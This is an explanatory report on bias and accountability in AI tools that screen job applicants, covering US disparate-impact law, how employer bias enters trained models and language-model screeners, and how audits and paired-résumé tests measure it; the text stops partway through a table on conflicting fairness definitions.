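# Bias and accountability when AI screens job applicants

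## What screening software does and what critics say is wrong with it

A screening tool is software that scores, ranks, filters or rejects job applicants. Many employers buy or rent one from a vendor, a company that builds such tools and sells them to several employers at once. The simplest tools reject applicants who lack a required license. The newest use a language model to read a résumé and write an assessment of it. Employers want these tools largely because they receive so many applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,746 positions at 156 employers, most of them large, and counted an average of 2,404 applications per position. Vendors also market the tools as a remedy for recruiters' prejudice. Critics reply that the software picks up employers' biases, makes them hard to see, and lets employers blame a machine for the result.

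### The path of one application

When someone applies for a payroll job at a large company, software can reject them at three points before any person reads the application: the knock-out questions, the scoring and the automated interview. It also affects their chances at stages where it doesn't reject anyone.

Sourcing happens before anyone applies. The employer advertises the job or has recruiters approach likely people, and software may draft the advertisement, choose who sees it or search a database of profiles. A search can pass over a qualified person even at this stage. In some organizations, most of the screening happens during this search. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the public employment agency Barcelona Activa, describes an analyst who turns each employer's vacancy into keywords, runs them through a matching platform and draws up a shortlist from the results. A jobseeker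 whom the platform ranks low may never learn that the vacancy existed.

Once the payroll applicant submits her résumé, a parser breaks it into fields such as employer, job title, dates and qualifications. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) cites processing speeds of about one résumé per second. Parsing rejects nobody, but if the parser misses her payroll certificate, every later step treats her as someone without one.

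The application form probably also contains knock-out questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country or holds a required certificate. If she gives a disqualifying answer, the system can send a rejection within seconds, without anyone opening her résumé.

If she gets through, a tool scores her or ranks her against the other applicants. The score may be crude. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, describes a conventional process in which recruiters work from the application and a "Resume Score" that measures how well its keywords match the job. Other tools score applicants on tasks. At pymetrics, the vendor whose records Bommasani and colleagues obtained, applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism, and a model turns their play into a number between 0 and 1. The vendor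 reuses the game results if the same person applies through its platform again within 330 days, so one session can count toward several jobs.

A cut-off then converts the score into an outcome. Bommasani and colleagues set it at 0.5, as pymetrics advised, and 41.8% of applications were classed as "do not recommend." They treat that as a rejection, since a hiring manager with thousands of applications per job is unlikely to look further. This is a reasonable approximation, but some pymetrics clients see three color bands or five tiers instead of a yes or no, and earlier research cited in the study found that when there were fewer applicants, employers still shortlisted 18% to 31% of those ranked in the bottom half.

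A ranked list can have the same effect without a stated cut-off. A recruiter with ten interview slots may start at the top and stop when the slots are full, so the applicant ranked 400th is rejected even though nobody decided to reject her.

The applicant may next have an interview with no human interviewer. In some versions she records answers to set questions, and in others the software conducts the conversation. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe video tools that analyze applicants' words, facial expressions and voices. In the process that *Better Together* studied, the AI interview takes place before recruiters review applications, and they can receive a report of it. An employer that sets a pass mark for such an interview can reject people whom no one has watched or heard. HR Dive reported on a survey of nearly 1,400 full-time workers in which 34% of companies used AI for interviews,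 and half of those companies let AI conduct the interviews.

In many hiring processes, a recruiter reads the application only after the software has screened it, often with a score or summary beside it. The recruiter picks a shortlist, and a hiring manager interviews the people on it.

### How many employers use it

The most solid recent figures come from a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human resources professionals by SHRM, their US association, published in *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026). It found that 27% of organizations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in human resources. Among extra-large organizations, 60% used AI in human resources. The recruiting figure covers more than screening, since it includes tasks such as scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements. It may also miss simple keyword filters, which some respondents would not call AI. That could partly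 explain why Bommasani and colleagues cite a far higher figure from earlier work, which found that over 90% of US employers used algorithms to screen or rank applicants.

No one knows precisely how many employers let AI reject applicants before a person reviews them. Two polls by companies that sell résumé help produced very different answers. MyPerfectResume polled 1,000 US human resources employees in March 2026 for *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, and 65% said that AI rejects candidates before human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*. In a Resume Genius survey of hiring managers the same year, 19% said that AI screens out some candidates under rules that people set, and 6% said that it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers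 Say They Use AI*. The companies asked different groups different questions, and neither poll is strong evidence.

### Three types of tool

Much of the argument about screening tools goes wrong because people have different software in mind.

Some tools apply a rule that the employer wrote, such as rejecting applicants who lack a particular certificate or have less than two years' experience. The rule may be unfair, but the employer chose it, and both the employer and a court could read it.

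Other tools use a model trained on past hiring. Nobody writes the criteria; the vendor gives a learning program examples of people the employer hired, and the program finds features that set them apart. For each client, pymetrics uses the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the choice of those employees is the main way an employer influences the model. The best-known failure of this type is an abandoned Amazon model that marked down résumés containing terms like "women's chess club." *Invisible Filters* (2025) explains that it did so because the hiring data behind it came mostly from men.

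The newest type is a general language model such as ChatGPT or Gemini. A recruiter gives it the job description and the résumés and asks which applicants fit. The model has not been trained on the employer's own hiring. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews, held between September and December 2025, with 22 US recruiters who used generative AI at work, 14 of whom discussed ChatGPT. The recruiters used such systems to define job requirements, write interview rubrics and summarize candidates, so a language model can influence who gets hired even when it doesn't score applicants.

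One employer may use all three types on the same application. The difference between them matters most when tracing where a tool's bias comes from. Bias in a written rule comes from the employer's own choice, bias in a trained model comes from the pattern of the employer's past choices, and a general language model may bring in associations from text unrelated to the employer.

### The legal and statistical terms

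US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination in hiring. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex, age or disability, as when an employer tells its software to reject women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice screens out one protected group more than another without sufficient job-related justification, even if the employer didn't intend it. Suppose the payroll employer rejects everyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history. If that removes more women than men, and the gap has no bearing on how well people run a payroll, the rule has a disparate impact.

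An investigator looking for disparate impact first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who pass a given stage. Dividing that rate by the highest group's rate gives the impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact.

Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply for the payroll job, and the tool passes 100 men and 36 women.

| | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
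|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 100 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 36 | 18% | 0.72 |

The women's ratio is 18 ÷ 25, or 0.72, which is below 0.8. It would have reached 0.8 if four more women had been successful.

The rule comes from 1978 guidelines. In their current text, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces US employment discrimination law, treats a ratio under four-fifths as evidence, but not proof, of "adverse impact", the guidelines' term for the disparity. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

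The payroll example shows why the second caveat matters. Bommasani and colleagues accept a disparity only if the ratio is below 0.8 and a standard test for comparing two proportions gives a value, z, of at least 1.96. Overall, 136 of the 600 applicants passed, or 22.7%. The test divides the gap between the two rates by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

z = (0.25 − 0.18) ÷ √(0.227 × 0.773 × (1/400 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.93

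The example fails the four-fifths rule but just misses statistical significance. If men and women had the same underlying chance of passing, a gap at least this wide would occur a little more than 5% of the time. With twice as many applicants and the same pass rates, z would be about 2.7, and the gap would be clearly significant.

An employer can also defend a tool that fails both tests. Under the guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it, for instance by showing that scores predict important parts of job performance. If two procedures work about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. The guidelines also have federal agencies look first at the hiring process as a whole. If the final figures show no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually examine each step, so a screening stage that has adverse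 impact can escape attention when later stages offset it.

These guidelines may not last, because the EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive rules under them. National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would remove the agency's standard but leave the law itself in place. The law firm Littler notes that claims of disparate treatment and disparate impact both remain available under federal and state law.

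### The critics' three claims

*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) summarizes the critics' case. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, grants that the technology has benefits but argues that, without guardrails, it can reject qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain. She also argues that data that represent some workers poorly can shut those workers out. She wants accountability to come from existing civil rights law. Such complaints usually contain three separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

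One criticism is that the tool reproduces the employer's bias. A tool would be biased if it treated otherwise identical applications differently when the name changed, or passed one group at a lower rate for no reason connected with the job. To show that the bias came from the employer, critics would also need evidence that its selections follow the employer's own rules or past decisions. That is plausible for a model trained on data about the employer's staff, but much less obvious for a general language model. The claim fails if the tools show no such gaps, or if the gaps reflect something the job really requires. A tool might also copy some of an employer's bias and still discriminate less than the recruiters it replaced. In that case the critics' claim would be true, but they would be wrong to prefer the recruiters.

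The claim that screening software conceals bias gains support if applicants do not know that software rejected them, if employers cannot examine what they bought, or if official checks miss disparities. Sharma and Molamohammadi report that employers cannot inspect vendors' algorithms and that applicants lack access to scoring methods, a problem that grows when several vendors supply parts of one system. But recruiters' reasons are hard to inspect too, so critics need to show that software hides bias better than people do. The claim would fail if outsiders could detect discrimination more easily from software's records than from a recruiter's memory, and with some software they clearly can. A pymetrics model gives the same result for the same game data, so Bommasani and colleagues could calculate how every applicant would have fared at every position, which no one could do with human recruiters.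 However, they could do this only because the vendor had agreed to hand over its data.

The accountability claim is that using screening software makes employers less accountable, either in court or in public opinion. It would be supported by lawsuits that fail because software, rather than the employer, screened the applicant, or by evidence that people blame an employer less for the same discrimination when software carried it out. The claim is wrong if courts hold employers fully liable for their tools and the public blames them just as much.

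The accountability claim could be right even if nobody meant to avoid responsibility, so it doesn't need proof of a motive. An accusation of masking does, because lawyers and scholars use that term for deliberate discrimination behind an apparently neutral rule or model. The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* reports that Workday, the vendor that applicants are suing in *Mobley v. Workday*, says its tools "do not make hiring decisions". The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed said they made the decisions themselves, but they relied on AI for the criteria and summaries behind those decisions. Many had felt pressure to adopt AI, from their superiors or from the need to keep up. Even if everyone involved acts in good faith, a rejected applicant may find no one who will answer for the rejection.

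## How an employer's bias gets into a screening tool

An employer can end up with a discriminatory screening tool without intending to. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) argues that bias can enter when the employer defines a good employee, when it picks past examples for the model to learn from, and when the data contain features that stand in for race or sex. Barocas had already made this argument to the EEOC in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015). The employer can also add bias afterwards when it sets the cut-off, writes the filters or words the job advertisement.

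### Defining a good hire

Someone has to decide what counts as a good payroll clerk before a model can be trained to predict which applicants will become one. The employer might choose the clerks who stayed longest, those whose managers rated them highest, or the applicants recruiters liked. Barocas and Selbst point out that reasonable people will disagree about the right definition, and that each may affect protected groups differently. Suppose women leave the payroll office sooner than men because its shifts clash with school hours. A model that predicts length of service will score women lower, even though every record it was trained on is accurate. Using managers' ratings instead avoids that problem but brings in any prejudices the managers have.

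Recruiters face the same choice and usually don't write their answer down. With software, the employer at least has to commit to a definition that others can challenge. Barocas and Selbst argue that if the trait the model predicts has too little to do with the job, the employer can't justify the resulting disparity, however accurate the prediction.

The definition also affects how well the tool works. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) used records from a Fortune 500 firm that was recruiting for consulting, financial analysis and data science. They trained some models to predict whether an applicant would join the firm if interviewed, and another to imitate the recruiters who chose the interviewees. Among employees with later records, scores from the models that predicted hiring tracked performance ratings and promotions more closely than scores from the model that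 imitated recruiters. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because it covers only the few people the firm both hired and kept records on.

### Past decisions as training labels

A training label is the answer attached to each past example, such as "advanced" or "rejected." If the labels record recruiters' decisions, the model learns to predict those decisions, including the prejudiced ones. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges and historically Black colleges. The model has no information that those decisions were wrong, so it counts a degree from one of these colleges against the next applicant. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns of a feedback loop in which the model carries old bias into new decisions.

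But a manager's prejudice against a group can also lead a model to favor that group. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved that this can happen when the labels record job performance, which an employer knows only for the people it hired. Suppose that interview scores, which nobody records, are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that people who interview better also work better. A prejudiced manager hires white applicants who score above 5 and Black applicants who score above 7. The white employees then average 7.5 and the Black employees 8.5. A model trained on résumés, race and job performance learns that Black employees outperform white employees with similar résumés, so it favors Black applicants. This advantage grows with the manager's prejudice.

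Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The reversal disappears if the model learns from the manager's decisions instead, or if the employer counts everyone it rejected as a poor performer. It also requires a fair measure of performance, so prejudiced ratings could undo it. Selective records can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes how a model trained only on the women who got the job can understate women's performance relative to men's.

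The theorem shows that biased data need not produce a biased model. This is only limited reassurance about screening tools, because Rambachan and Roth note that hiring models commonly use the human decision as the label. Pymetrics's models contrast a client's current employees with random profiles, so they also learn largely from whom the employer chose to hire.

### Amazon's abandoned model

In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported the tool's history for Reuters, citing five people familiar with it. Amazon began the work in 2014. The system rated applicants from one to five stars. Engineers built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught each to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. These résumés had been sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men.

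By 2015, Amazon had realized that its system's ratings of applicants for software development and other technical jobs weren't gender-neutral. The system penalized the word "women's," marked down graduates of two women's colleges, and favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured," which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had identified, but couldn't be sure they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

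It is unclear whether the tool kept anyone from being hired. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates," but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin doesn't say how large the penalty was.

Dastin doesn't say how the training résumés were labeled, so it is also unclear whose bias the system learned. A shortage of women among past applicants doesn't show that Amazon's recruiters treated women unfairly. If the labels recorded recruiters' decisions, and the women who applied had done as well as the men, the shortage alone would not have taught the model to penalize the word "women's." But if the engineers simply treated past résumés as examples of good applicants, the model could have penalized words that were rare on those résumés, whatever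 the recruiters had done. The case is good evidence that a model can learn a gender penalty that nobody wrote, but much weaker evidence that this model copied the prejudice of particular recruiters.

### Groups missing from the data

An employer that has hired few older people will have few examples of successful older employees to train a model on. If those few had different credentials from their younger colleagues, Barocas and Selbst argue, the model will learn to value the younger group's credentials and overlook theirs. Data that lack detail cause a similar problem. Employers rely heavily on the reputation of an applicant's university, which may reveal little about job skills, and members of some protected groups are less likely to have attended a prestigious one. More detailed information might identify the good applicants among them, but unlike the university's name, it costs money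 to collect.

Li and colleagues estimated how much a model's handling of thin data can change who gets interviewed. Black or Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of those the firm's recruiters chose to interview. A conventional model, which picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of joining the firm, would have cut that share to 4.2%. An alternative model, which gave extra credit to applicants whose predictions were less certain and then learned from the results, would have raised it to 24.3%.

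The alternative model's picks were nearly as good. By one of Li and colleagues' estimates, the firm would have hired 32% of the conventional model's picks and 27% of the alternative's, compared with 10% of the recruiters' picks. They had to estimate these rates because the firm never interviewed many of the people the models preferred. Even so, a design choice led to very different selections from the same employer's records, so a vendor can't attribute the whole result to its client's data.

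### Proxies and the cut-off

A screening tool can still be biased after sex, race and age are deleted from its training data, because other details about applicants can act as proxies for them.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women once applied for the payroll job, and 300 in each group were qualified. Recruiters advanced 80% of the qualified men, 60% of the qualified women and nobody else. The labels therefore mark 24% of the men and 18% of the women as successes. The vendor removes sex from the data, but one phrase, perhaps the name of a women's professional network, appears on 40% of the women's résumés and 2% of the men's. Qualified and unqualified applicants are equally likely to have it.

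| | With the phrase | Without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 600 |
| Men | 20 | 980 |
| Expected number advanced | 76.8 | 343.2 |
| Model's score | 18.3% | 21.7% |

The score is the share of each column whom recruiters advanced:

With the phrase: (0.18 × 400 + 0.24 × 20) ÷ 420 ≈ 18.3%

Without the phrase: (0.18 × 600 + 0.24 × 980) ÷ 1,580 ≈ 21.7%

This correctly predicts what the recruiters would have done, but it is worthless as a guide to ability because 30% of the applicants in each column are qualified.

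The tool can produce a wider disparity than the one it learned from the recruiters, even though women score only 1.3 points lower than men on average. If the employer sets the cut-off at 20%, everyone without the phrase passes and everyone with it fails. The tool then passes 98% of men and 60% of women, an impact ratio of 0.61, compared with the recruiters' own ratio of 18 ÷ 24, or 0.75.

Real models use many features, including some that do reflect ability, so a single phrase will rarely decide the outcome. Suppose this model also uses features that identify who is qualified. It gives unqualified applicants a score of zero, qualified applicants with the phrase 61%, and qualified applicants without it 72%. A cut-off of 50% passes every qualified applicant of either sex, which is fairer than the recruiters were. A cut-off of 65% rejects 40% of the qualified women and 2% of the qualified men.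 An employer might raise the cut-off from 50% to 65% just because more people had applied.

The phrase would be hard to defend once someone checked it against job performance. Other proxies are harder to dismiss because they predict something the employer cares about. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a vendor that found the distance between home and work to be one of the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit. Because many neighborhoods are racially segregated, distance can also correlate with race, so Evolv left it out, though other companies used it. Barocas and Selbst think disparate impact law deals poorly with accurate proxies, and they see no obvious point at which a useful feature becomes too closely correlated with a protected trait.

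Removing the obvious proxies may not be enough either. *Study of the influence of a biased database* (2025), which simulated biased hiring data, found that when strongly correlated variables remained, algorithms made much the same predictions as they did with the complete data. Lab Manager's *Algorithms for Hiring* describes a subtler version of the problem, which De-Arteaga and colleagues found in models that predict people's occupations from their biographies. The researchers used 397,340 biographies and applied three common types of fairness correction, but the models still associated the word "empowerment" with women and were less likely to classify female surgeons as surgeons if they used it. Corrections applied to the results after training did not reduce this effect. Predicting an occupation is a different task from choosing whom to interview, so the study doesn't measure how many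 applicants lose out this way.

Leaving out protected traits sometimes works, though. When Li and colleagues left race, ethnicity and gender out of the model that gave credit for uncertainty, it still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

### Masking

An employer could also seek out proxies on purpose. Barocas and Selbst describe how it might use data to find a reliable but nonobvious stand-in for race or sex and make that a hiring criterion. In the payroll example, the same women would fail whether the model had found the phrase or a prejudiced manager had picked it, so an outsider who saw only the results couldn't tell which had happened. The manager's choice would be disparate treatment, while the model's discovery would normally raise a question of disparate impact.

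In 2015, Barocas and Selbst wrote that masking was technically possible but less urgent a concern than unintentional discrimination. They argued that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from a complex and costly disguise. Discrimination is still hard to prove, but cost is less of an obstacle now that a manager can type an instruction into a chatbot instead of commissioning a data-mining project. None of this establishes how often masking occurs, and successful cases would be hard to count.

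### A rule written into the software

An employer can write discrimination directly into a filter, without a trained model or a proxy. The EEOC (2022) accused iTutorGroup of doing this when it hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the lawsuit, iTutorGroup, a group of three related companies, programmed its application software in 2020 to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. HR Dive reported that the rule allegedly came to light through an applicant whom iTutorGroup rejected immediately after she gave her real birth date. About a day later she applied again, changing only her birth date to a more recent one, and iTutorGroup offered her an interview.

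iTutorGroup settled the case in 2023 for $365,000, which the EEOC (2023) said would go to applicants whom the software had rejected because of age. The *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023) barred the company from screening tutors by age and from asking for their birth dates before making a job offer. By then, the company had stopped hiring tutors in the United States. It denied the allegations and disputed that its tutors were employees protected by the age discrimination law. Because it settled without admitting wrongdoing, no court decided whether it had used the rule.

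Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) presented this as the agency's first settlement over AI discrimination in hiring. The alleged rule hardly needs AI, since it only compares an applicant's age with one of two cutoffs. If the allegation was true, this was clear disparate treatment, and the software would have contained better evidence of it than most recruiters leave. The applicant could detect the rule because it depended on one field that she could change. If the software had used year of graduation as a proxy for age, the same test might have led only to another unexplained rejection.

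### The wording of advertisements and prompts

An employer can affect a general language model's scores without writing a rule or supplying training data, because the model responds to the job description and instructions it receives. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested whether the wording of a job advertisement changes how language models treat different groups. It used six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and DeepSeek.

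For the gender test, the researchers prepared 40 advertisements, half with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and half with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive." For the race test, they prepared 20 pairs of advertisements, each pair with the same job title. One version stressed equal opportunity, while the other asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style." They told each model to act as a recruitment agent and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly it would recommend the job to a candidate. In a separate task, the model played a jobseeker of a stated sex or race and rated its interest in the job.

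Women's average recommendation was 7.53 with the cooperative wording and 6.72 with the competitive wording. Men's went from 7.11 to 6.85, a change that could easily be chance. On a scale from 0, when neither set of scores tends to be higher, to 1, when every score in one set is higher than every score in the other, the effect size was 0.31 for women and 0.12 for men. The body of the advertisement caused the shift, since job titles alone had no significant effect. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the result as a penalty on women, but it would fit the averages at least as well to say that cooperative wording put women 0.42 points ahead of men and competitive wording left them 0.13 behind.

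The effects by race were larger:

| Stated race | Recruiter, equal-opportunity wording | Recruiter, cultural-fit wording | Jobseeker, equal-opportunity wording | Jobseeker, cultural-fit wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 8.11 | 7.42 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 8.48 | 6.88 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | 8.43 | 7.35 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | 8.52 | 7.27 |

In the recruiter task, the effect size of the change in wording was 0.74 for Black candidates, 0.76 for Hispanic candidates, 0.65 for Asian candidates and 0.32 for White candidates. The cultural-fit wording narrowed the other groups' lead over White candidates, who still had the lowest average with both wordings. Mistral was an exception, scoring non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones when the advertisement used the cultural-fit wording. In the jobseeker task, White personas went from the least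 interested to the most interested.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi then repeated the jobseeker task without specifying a race. Cultural-fit wording still lowered interest by 0.73 points, about the same as for White personas. For Black personas it lowered interest by 1.60 points, so the racial label was associated with a further drop of 0.87 points. The gender effect for women also depended on the role assigned in the prompt, and nearly disappeared when the models played jobseekers instead of recruiters.

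These figures probably overstate what would happen with real applications. The prompts stated the candidate's sex or race outright and gave no work history, so the models had almost nothing else to judge. Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that this likely enlarged the effects. Real résumés rarely state race, and tests that vary the name on a full résumé are more realistic. The models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and their task was to recommend jobs to people rather than choose among applicants. Because the models gave ratings and rejected nobody, an impact ratio can't be calculated from the reported averages. The results still give an employer reason to test its tool with more than one advertisement, because a tool that treats two groups alike with one advertisement may not do so with another.

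## How bias in a screening tool is measured

Investigators mostly use two designs to test a screening tool for bias. In an outcome comparison, they use real applicants' records to compare how often each group passed. In a paired-résumé test, they submit invented applications that are identical except for a cue to the applicant's group, such as the name, and compare the decisions.

The two designs can produce different results for the same tool. In the payroll example, the model marked down résumés that mentioned a women's professional network, and a cut-off of 20% passed 98% of men and 60% of women. An outcome comparison would show this gap, but a paired-résumé test that swapped only a man's name for a woman's would find no difference, because the model never used the name.

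### Comparing real outcomes

To compare outcomes, the investigator needs a list of everyone who applied, each person's group, and their result at the stage in question. The investigator decides whom to count, then calculates the impact ratio. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a question-and-answer guide to the 1978 guidelines, excludes applicants who withdraw. Under the guide, employers compare men with women and racial groups with each other, but they don't have to check subgroups such as Black women.

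The Barcelona Activa audit shows how much such choices matter. *Applied and Filtered* covers about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each matching one candidate with one vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. That works out to an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Shortlisting rates for particular kinds of job were less equal:

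| Vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The audit presents this as a case of equal overall figures hiding differences in the breakdown. That is partly right, but the overall figures are for hiring and the breakdown is for shortlisting, so some of the contrast may come from comparing different stages. The year also matters, because the overall shortlisting gap between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022.

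An outcome comparison usually can't explain the gap it finds. The Barcelona records contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience, so the audit couldn't compare equally qualified men and women. It also couldn't separate the effect of the matching platform from the effects of the analysts' choices or the mix of candidates. In addition, 24% of records didn't give a gender. The EEOC guidelines allow for another complication, which is that a recruitment drive that attracts many inexperienced women may lower women's selection rate even though the tool hasn't changed.

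People who never enter the records are harder still to account for. The Barcelona data included nobody aged 55 or over, although that group made up 15.6% of the city's active labor force. Older workers may not have registered, the search process may have excluded them, or someone may have cut them from the dataset. A group with no recorded applicants has no selection rate, so the usual calculation would miss the problem.

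### Changing only the name

The woman who reapplied to iTutorGroup with a later birth date in effect ran a paired-résumé test with one pair. One pair can be enough to expose a fixed rule, but researchers need many pairs to detect a tendency that affects only some decisions.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted a design that economists had used on human employers. They took 6,006 entry-level US job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They showed a language model the posting and one candidate at a time, and told it to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen. They turned off the random variation in the model's answers so that chance wouldn't produce different decisions on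 the same application.

One of the models was GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. It gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it advanced only the candidate with the White name, and in 443 only the candidate with the Black name. The callback gap is the difference between those two counts, divided by the number of pairs:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

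McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the gap. It uses only the pairs that received different decisions, because the others favor neither name. If the names made no difference, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. The difference between the two counts would typically be around √1,396, or 37. The actual difference was 510. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is:

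χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

The 1 is a small correction for using whole-number counts. Chance alone would produce a statistic above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 would be extremely unlikely by chance. Each posting had four pairs, which weren't fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also recalculated the gap 2,000 times from random samples of whole postings. This gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

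This design identifies a cause because only the name differed within a pair, so the name must have changed the decision. The researchers didn't need to know who was qualified or to see any employer's records.

But the design removes every other difference between the groups. A tool that rejects people with career gaps will treat two identical résumés identically, even if it screens out far more women than men in practice. Invented applications may also be unlike the ones an employer receives, so the callback gap doesn't measure how many real applicants lose out. The result can depend on how the tester poses the question. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) found an apparent impact ratio of 0.39 when they forced models to choose between two résumés, but the disparity disappeared when they allowed ties.

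### A certain gap and a large gap

A gap can be statistically significant and still pass the four-fifths rule. In the race test, GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 91% of all candidates, with a gap of 2.12 percentage points. This implies that it advanced about 92.1% of candidates with White names and 89.9% of those with Black names. The impact ratio is 89.9 ÷ 92.1, or about 0.98, which is above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

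The ratio is so high because the model advanced nearly everyone. But the rejection rates were about 7.9% and 10.1%, so candidates with Black names were about a quarter more likely to be turned down. The EEOC guide gives a similar example in which a ban on applicants with arrest records passes 96% of white applicants and 90% of Hispanic applicants. The impact ratio is 0.94, but the agency would still find adverse impact because the number of applicants is large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

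A callback gap is hard to interpret without the callback rate, because the same gap in percentage points is a larger relative difference in a more selective tool. If a tool advanced only 5% of candidates overall, a gap of 2.12 points would mean rates of about 6.1% and 3.9%, and an impact ratio of 0.65.

With small samples, by contrast, a tool can fail the four-fifths rule even when the difference is not statistically significant. Suppose a tester submits 50 pairs, and the tool advances 10 candidates with White names and 7 with Black names. The impact ratio is 0.70, which fails the rule. If only the White-named candidate advanced in five pairs and only the Black-named candidate in two, McNemar's statistic is (3 − 1)² ÷ 7, or about 0.6, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Seven coin tosses would split 5–2 or more unevenly 45% of the time.

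The EEOC guide describes an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The Black selection rate is 0.75 times the white rate, but it would have been the higher of the two if the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant. The agency wouldn't assume adverse impact from these figures alone, though it might if the pattern continued. It also doesn't rely mainly on significance tests, because with few hires they are likely to miss even a large real difference.

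### Why definitions of fairness conflict

Even with plenty of data, people can disagree about what an unbiased result would be. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for the payroll job. In Group A, 50 would do it well, and in Group B, 30 would, perhaps because fewer of them had been able to get the training. These shares are the groups' base rates. The employer's cut-off for Group A passes 40 of the qualified applicants and 10 of the unqualified. The table shows what could happen with three cut-offs for Group B, if the tool is about equally good at judging both groups.

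| | Qualified who pass | Unqualified who pass | Selection rate | Share of those passed who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50% | 80% |
| Group B, equal error rates | 24 of 30 (80%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 38% | 63% |
| Group B, equally accurate passes | 16 of 30 (53%) | 4 of 70 (6%) | 20% | 80% |
| Group B, equal selection rates | 27 of 30 (90%) | 23 of 70 (33%) | 50% | 54% |

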